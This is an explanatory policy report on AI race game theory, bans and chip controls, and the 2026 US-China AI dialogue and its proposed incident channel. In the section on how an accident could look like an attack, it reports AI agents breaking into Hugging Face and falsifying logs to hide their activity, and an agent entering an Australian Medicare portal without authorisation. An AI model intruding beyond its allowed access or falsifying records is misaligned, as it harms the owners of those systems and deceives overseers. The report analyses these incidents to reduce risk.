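If no team knows any capability, even its own, each weighs a better chance of winning against a higher risk of disaster. A small cut in safety raises a team's chance of winning in proportion to 1/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth se. But with n teams, the team would have won anyway in one case out of n, and in those cases the cut only adds risk. The gain and the loss balance when se/µ = 1/n, so each team chooses s = µ/(en), again up to a maximum of 1.

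The paper's formulas give the following probabilities of disaster when µ is 1 and hostility is 0.5.

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| No team's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 56% | 72% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

Surprisingly, information increases the danger. Teams that know nothing can't discover that they are behind, or that a competitor is close, so they have less reason to take risks. Once teams know their own capability, also knowing everyone else's makes the race safer in the cases shown in the table, but it can make the race more dangerous when teams are more hostile to each other.

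More teams usually mean more danger, except when capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own. In that case, only weak teams take large risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many competitors.

Armstrong and colleagues mention that their model leaves out uncertain information, different levels of hostility between teams, and teams' doubts about how safe their own work is. The teams in the model also cannot negotiate with, inspect or sabotage each other. The lead stays fixed, whereas real developers can narrow it through distillation. The model also assumes that safety work always slows a team down, but a company may sell more of an AI model that reliably does what users ask. Nobody knows how to convert a lead in months into a value of D, so the percentages illustrate how the race works and are not forecasts.

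*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) includes risks missing from earlier work that build up over time for everyone, such as misuse and the spread of dangerous models. It finds that these risks could create conditions for cooperation. According to the Washington Examiner's *Mutually assured malfunction and the new AI cold war*, Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman also used game theory and concluded that a race to superintelligence would be more dangerous for international stability than the nuclear race.

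### What bans do to the race

Armstrong and colleagues do not discuss bans on AI models, so the following points are inferences from their model of an AI race. A ban could make the race safer by widening the lead, or more dangerous by increasing hostility between the two countries. It could also change what each side knows about the other.

Chip controls, the rental rule and defences against distillation are the measures most likely to widen the American lead. If they raised D from 0.2 to 0.3 and hostility stayed at 0.5, the probability of disaster would fall from 60% to 40%. But if they also raised hostility to 0.75, the probability would return to 60% (last row of the first race table). A ban reduces the risk only if it increases the lead by a larger percentage than it increases hostility. Nobody can measure hostility this precisely, but China's threat of countermeasures after the rental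 rule suggests that such measures do increase it.

For a wider lead to reduce the risk, the leader must also use it for safety. In the model it does so automatically, because it has no reason to go faster than it needs to win. A government that always wanted a larger lead would never use any of it for safety.

The effect of restrictions on Chinese developers also depends on whether the teams are countries or companies. If they are companies, D is the gap between the best two, which may both be American, so the restrictions may not change it. The restrictions would still remove a reason American companies give for not slowing down.

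Bans on use probably do little to change the lead. Airbnb and DoorDash say they have never paid a Chinese developer, so barring them from using Chinese models would not reduce those developers' revenue. Removing DeepSeek from government computers does not deprive the company of chips or researchers. Such bans may slightly increase hostility, which in this model makes them slightly harmful to AI safety, regardless of their effect on data security. The Fable 5 shutdown was too short to change the lead much, but a long one would have deprived the leading side of revenue and experience with users.

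Beijing's draft export rules are more likely to affect what each side knows about the other's models. American testers can currently download Chinese models and measure what they can do. If Beijing stopped approving new open releases, Washington would know less about the best Chinese models, and both sides would move closer to knowing only their own capability. In the two-team example, this shift raises the probability of disaster from 42% to 56%, though it could lower the probability if the teams were more hostile.

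MAIM gives a stronger reason to worry about secrecy than the race model does. Teams in the race model can't attack each other, so not knowing a rival's progress can only affect how carefully they work. A government that doesn't know how far its rival has got may assume the worst and attack. Karl Mueller of RAND emphasises in his chapter of the collection that leaders act on what they believe about a rival's AI, whether or not they are right. A ban that hides a country's models could therefore make a preventive attack more likely, even if the country is well behind.

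## The US-China talks on AI in 2026

In 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold talks on AI and to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. An AI accident could seem to confirm a government's worst fears about its rival. The two governments have published only a few sentences about the talks and the channel.

### Geneva and Lima

The two governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* reports that the Americans described the talks as "candid and constructive" and that the Chinese description was similar. But *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) reports that the Chinese officials treated American worries about runaway AI as academic and soon turned to export controls. Jake Sullivan, then President Biden's national security adviser,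 says that Chinese officials naturally suspect a trap in any American proposal to limit a capability.

On 16 November 2024 Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The statement covers the decision to launch but not the warning systems a leader would rely on, so it is narrower than the agreement to keep AI out of nuclear command and control that press accounts often describe. American policy already required human control of that decision, so the statement committed Washington to little that was new. Neither government can inspect the other's command system to check compliance.

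Sullivan still values the statement because it proved the two countries could agree on something about AI. China had indicated in August 2024 that a second round of talks would follow, according to Geopolitechs' *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue*. Sullivan says he urged the incoming Trump team to continue the dialogue, but it did not resume for almost two years.

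### The Beijing and Washington summits

President Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, and China's Foreign Ministry then announced that he and Xi had agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent counted talks on "AI protocols" among the visit's three most important achievements, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* in the newsletter aisafetychina. South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026) reports that both governments were worried that terrorists and criminal gangs would misuse AI. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, however, the sociologist Junmin Wang says the summit produced almost nothing on science and technology.

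Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng, who also lead the trade negotiations, met in New York on 20 September. Their teams held the first session of the AI dialogue as part of the trade talks, according to a Chinese Commerce Ministry statement in Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. Xi made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September, and each government then published its own account of the results. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the American account, and Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) summarises the Chinese one.

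| | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | Dialogue on artificial intelligence |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | To exchange views on risks and benefits |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Incidents | Agreement to establish a communication channel for SI incidents | Agreement to establish a communication channel for AI-related incidents |

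Apart from the name, the two accounts match. Both commit the governments to talk and to set up a channel, but neither limits what AI a country may build or how it may use it, or includes anything like the inspections in MIRI's draft treaty. The Greek technology site InfoCom notes that the White House gave no starting date for the channel, and that it is unclear which incidents would justify using it and what information the governments would share.

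Bessent has been more specific about the aims. In a November speech, he said he expected the two countries to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that he has also suggested discussing how to respond to uncontrollable AI agents and to the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups. These are the US government's hopes for the agenda. When a reporter asked whether the dialogue would be enough to govern AI globally, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun repeated China's position that the United Nations should be the main channel, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

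### The November exchange

It is unclear whether the exchange due by November took place as a separate meeting. Before leaving for the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, Bessent said the two sides would advance the dialogue there, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November and discussed AI, among other subjects. Neither government appears to have announced a separate session, its participants or an agreed text. The presidents' conversation may have been the promised exchange, or officials may have met without publicity.

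The most important result became public on 20 November, when Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" made by AI. Later in the interview, he said the agreement meant that "no major military operation" should start without a human being involved. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes both versions. The first would forbid a drone to choose a target by itself, while the second would allow this as long as a person had ordered the operation.

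The Chinese account is more general. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (Global Times, 2026) reports Xi as saying that the two countries should guard against the safety risks of AI and ensure that it "always remains under human control", but its summary of his remarks does not mention military decisions. *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (VOA) notes that no written statement after the talks included the agreement Bessent described. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) adds that neither side has explained how the agreement would work.

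Even the stricter version would leave open what "involved" means. An officer who has ten seconds to approve a machine's list of targets is involved, but may not exercise much judgment. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions must stay in human hands, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations. Both armed forces want to use AI to act faster. *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026) reports that Defense Secretary Hegseth had announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September.

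After the summit, Trump said that he and Xi had agreed on some "joint guardrails" and wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but he did not describe any.

### How an accident could look like an attack

The incident channel is meant for cases where an AI agent breaks into a foreign computer system without being told to. The country that owns the system may think another government ordered the attack, and may retaliate. This danger did not exist when diplomats met in Geneva.

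If an agent built by an American company broke into a Chinese electricity supplier's network during a training exercise, Chinese investigators might trace the intrusion to American servers, and then to a company that also works for the Pentagon. They could not see the instructions the agent had received, and they might find that the intruder had tried to hide, as a professional spy would. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 tried to conceal their activity by falsifying logs, according to a Reuters report cited in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*.

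Beijing would then have to decide how to respond without knowing whether more intrusions were coming. It could demand an explanation, expel diplomats, or break into an American electricity network so it could threaten the same damage. During a crisis over Taiwan, Chinese commanders might read the intrusion as preparation for war. Washington would then fear for its own networks, as in any security dilemma.

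The American government might be unable to explain an attack by AI agents because it might not know what happened. Hugging Face disclosed the July attack on the 16th, but OpenAI did not conclude until the 20th that its own agents had probably carried it out, so for four days even the developer could not have given a reliable account.

A case in Australia shows that the delay can be much longer. On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained access to a government data portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI told the Australian government on 10 September, twelve weeks later. Australia is a close American ally, and the incident did not become a military matter.

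The same delay could be dangerous between rivals. If the portal had been Chinese and Beijing had discovered the intrusion in June, it would have asked Washington about it. American officials who knew nothing would have denied involvement in good faith, then had to admit in September that the intruder was American. Beijing could easily have concluded that the denial was a lie and the new explanation a cover story.

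A channel between the governments would not by itself have shortened those twelve weeks, because the American government can't pass on what a company has not told it. Paul Triolo, the consultant, told VOA that each country therefore first needs a domestic rule requiring its large AI companies to report serious incidents. The AI Kill Switch Act would give American companies 15 days to report. That is much shorter than twelve weeks, but a government that has just found an intruder in its power grid is unlikely to wait 15 days before acting.

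### What a warning would have to contain

The two governments have not published a format for these warnings. The Medicare and Hugging Face cases suggest that a useful format would need to cover at least four things.

| Content of the message | How the receiver could check it | Why it might still have doubts |
|---|---|---|
| Which systems the agent entered, and when | Compare the list with its own logs | The sender may have listed only the intrusions it expected the receiver to find |
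| Why the sender believes nobody ordered the intrusion | Study records of the agent's instructions and actions | The records come from the sender, which could have altered them |
| Whether the agent has stopped, and how | Watch for further activity | The agent may have left copies of itself or stolen passwords elsewhere |
| What data the agent copied or changed | Compare files with backups | The sender may have kept a copy of the data |

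The second item is the hardest to establish, because an intelligence agency caught in a deliberate operation would also claim that an AI agent had acted alone. That excuse will become more believable once such accidents are common, and it would be especially useful to a government secretly sabotaging a rival's AI projects.

A sender can make its message more convincing by sending it before the receiver has noticed anything and by revealing the flaw that the agent used to get in. The receiver would then repair the flaw, so a spy agency would lose much more by revealing it than a government that had nothing to do with the intrusion.

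The best evidence that nobody ordered an intrusion might be a step-by-step record of the agent's reasoning. But Anthropic and OpenAI hide this reasoning to prevent distillation, and a long record would also show Beijing how an advanced model plans an attack. A Chinese developer would have similar worries about sending its records to Washington. One solution would be to let a few technical officials inspect the record without keeping a copy. Triolo likewise thinks the channel's durability will depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information.

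The two governments also have to agree on when a warning is necessary. Triolo thinks unauthorised access by an autonomous agent is one likely trigger. Kyle Chan of Brookings thinks the governments would concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. Chan's threshold would produce fewer warnings and reveal less, but it would have excluded the Medicare intrusion unless that caused serious harm. A warning may matter most when an agent has entered a power grid without damaging it, so access to critical systems should probably require a warning even if it causes no damage.

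The United States and the Soviet Union faced a similar question about nuclear accidents. In a 1971 agreement, each promised to notify the other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and create a risk of nuclear war. That threshold was easier to define because a nuclear weapon is a distinct object and few people have access to one, whereas companies run huge numbers of AI agents and most of the agents' errors are harmless.

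Neither country has an obvious office to run the channel. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes several American agencies competing for authority over AI testing and at least nine Chinese bodies with an interest in the subject, but no Chinese agency with clear power to evaluate the risks of frontier models. The two governments will need at least one to two years to build up layers of cooperation, according to the paper.

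In unofficial talks in Dubai in November 2025, experts from both countries used specific scenarios to work out what each side means by "loss of control", according to *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security Successfully Held* (2025) from Tsinghua University's CISS. Such definitions could save time in an emergency, because officials would not have to argue about terms while an AI agent was still running.

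### The Washington–Moscow hotline

The best-known precedent is the hotline between Washington and Moscow, which followed the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. During the crisis, the American government needed almost twelve hours to receive and decode one of Nikita Khrushchev's long messages proposing a settlement. Moscow later broadcast messages on the radio because its normal diplomatic channels were too slow. The two governments agreed on a direct line in June 1963, and it began working on 30 August. It used a pair of teleprinter links, and the written messages gave each side time to translate carefully and think before answering.

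The hotline proved useful during the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967. Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*, and American aircraft carriers launched planes to help it. Soviet leaders might have thought the United States was entering the war, so President Johnson used the hotline to tell them where the planes were going and why. An AI incident channel should serve a very similar purpose, letting one side explain an alarming act before the other reacts to it.

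Johnson's message was easier to believe than a message about an AI agent would be, because Soviet ships were following the American fleet and could see what its planes did. The victim of a computer intrusion sees only what happens on its own systems.

The hotline reduced the danger of a war starting through misunderstanding, but it could not stop a government from doing something it had decided to do. When Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, President Carter protested over the hotline. Leonid Brezhnev replied that the Afghan government had asked for help, although Soviet forces had just killed the Afghan president. The hotline also did nothing to end the arms race or the wars in which each side armed the other's enemies.

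A fast warning can also fail if the government that receives it does not pass it to the right people. In January 1995 Russian radar operators detected a scientific rocket launched from Norway and thought it might be an American missile. Norway had told Russia about the launch in advance, but the warning had not reached the operators. Russia activated President Yeltsin's nuclear command case for the first time, then realised that the rocket was moving away. A warning about an AI agent would have to reach the people defending the affected network, as well as their leaders.

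For most AI incidents, a better model may be the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers that Washington and Moscow set up under a 1987 agreement. Their staff exchange routine notices, such as those about missile launches, in formats agreed in advance. Regular use keeps the equipment working and lets staff recognise an unusual message. Melanie Sisson of Brookings told VOA that an incident affecting nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure should quickly reach the two leaders. Other messages could stay with technical officials.

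### Chips in the bargaining

American export controls have been part of these talks since Chinese officials raised them in Geneva. The link between AI and export controls grew closer in 2026, when trade negotiators took over the talks. The Center for Global AI Innovative Governance at Fudan University says the trade teams took over because they had a frequent and stable channel, and predicts that the AI dialogue will therefore lean towards trade issues such as export controls.

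The timing of American decisions gives some support to the idea that the summits affected chip policy. Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* cites American media reports that Trump had postponed tougher limits on chips. When reporters asked him on 16 November about divisions in his administration over China, he said he did not think "you want to insult China just before you get there". But his Commerce Department announced the rule on rented computing power that same day, three days before he met Xi.

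China had objected to the rule, but it did not mention AI chips in its official account of the Shenzhen meeting. Xi spoke more generally of managing differences that the two countries could not yet resolve. Bessent said afterwards that the H200 remained the most advanced chip China could buy under licence and that the new limits on remote access would stay. Trump told Fox News that week that he might allow sales of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips in two or three years, when they would no longer be the most advanced. This could equally be an offer to Beijing or a sales policy he would follow anyway.

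There is no public evidence that either government has traded a chip rule or a ban on a model for a promise about AI safety. The bans on DeepSeek don't appear in the published results of the September summit. For now the two governments seem to be negotiating about incidents while still restricting each other. Bessent defends this approach by saying that competition has "nothing to do with" human control of military operations. He is right that a country can compete in AI and still want to avoid an accidental war, but the restrictions make each side less willing to share the technical details needed to make a warning convincing.

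### First step or delay?

Sceptics have good reason to doubt that China would answer in a crisis, because it has withheld military contact during past disputes even when channels existed. The two countries opened a direct telephone link between their defence ministries in 2008. In August 2022, China suspended several military contacts to protest against House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart. Beijing refused, saying that Washington had not created the proper atmosphere for a conversation.

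An AI channel might fail in the same way. Trade negotiators lead the dialogue, so it could also stop if the trade truce, which runs until 10 January 2027, broke down. But a country whose hospital or power grid is under attack by a foreign AI agent has a practical motive to answer even when relations are bad, because it needs information to stop the attack. The balloon call would mainly have let Washington explain what it had done.

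Another worry is that one side will use the talks to gain time. Chinese commentators cited by Asia Times suspect that Washington asked for talks because it feared losing the AI race, and expect it to tighten its controls anyway. American critics of engagement fear that Beijing will use the talks to postpone restrictions while its developers catch up. So far, the talks have probably not delayed either side much. Washington adopted the rental rule during the talks, and Chinese developers kept releasing models. The danger would grow if a government gave up useful restrictions just to keep the talks going.

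Those who see a first step don't claim that the two governments trust each other. Edelman, a participant in the unofficial talks, says in Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026) that the talks rest on mutual interest. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may be close to the most that relations now allow, because China is near enough to the American frontier in AI to believe it can catch up. He still sees value in talks that help each government understand the risks of advanced AI and build some confidence.

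The 2024 talks support both views. The Geneva talks looked like a failure, but six months later the presidents agreed on the statement about nuclear weapons, which then led to no further agreement on AI for a year and a half. A narrow technical channel seems more achievable than a broad agreement, and its failure would do little harm as long as neither side relied on it for protection.

Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. By then, the two countries could each name an office to receive warnings, agree on a short list of incidents that require a warning, and hold a test exchange. None of this would require either country to slow its AI development or relax its restrictions on the other.
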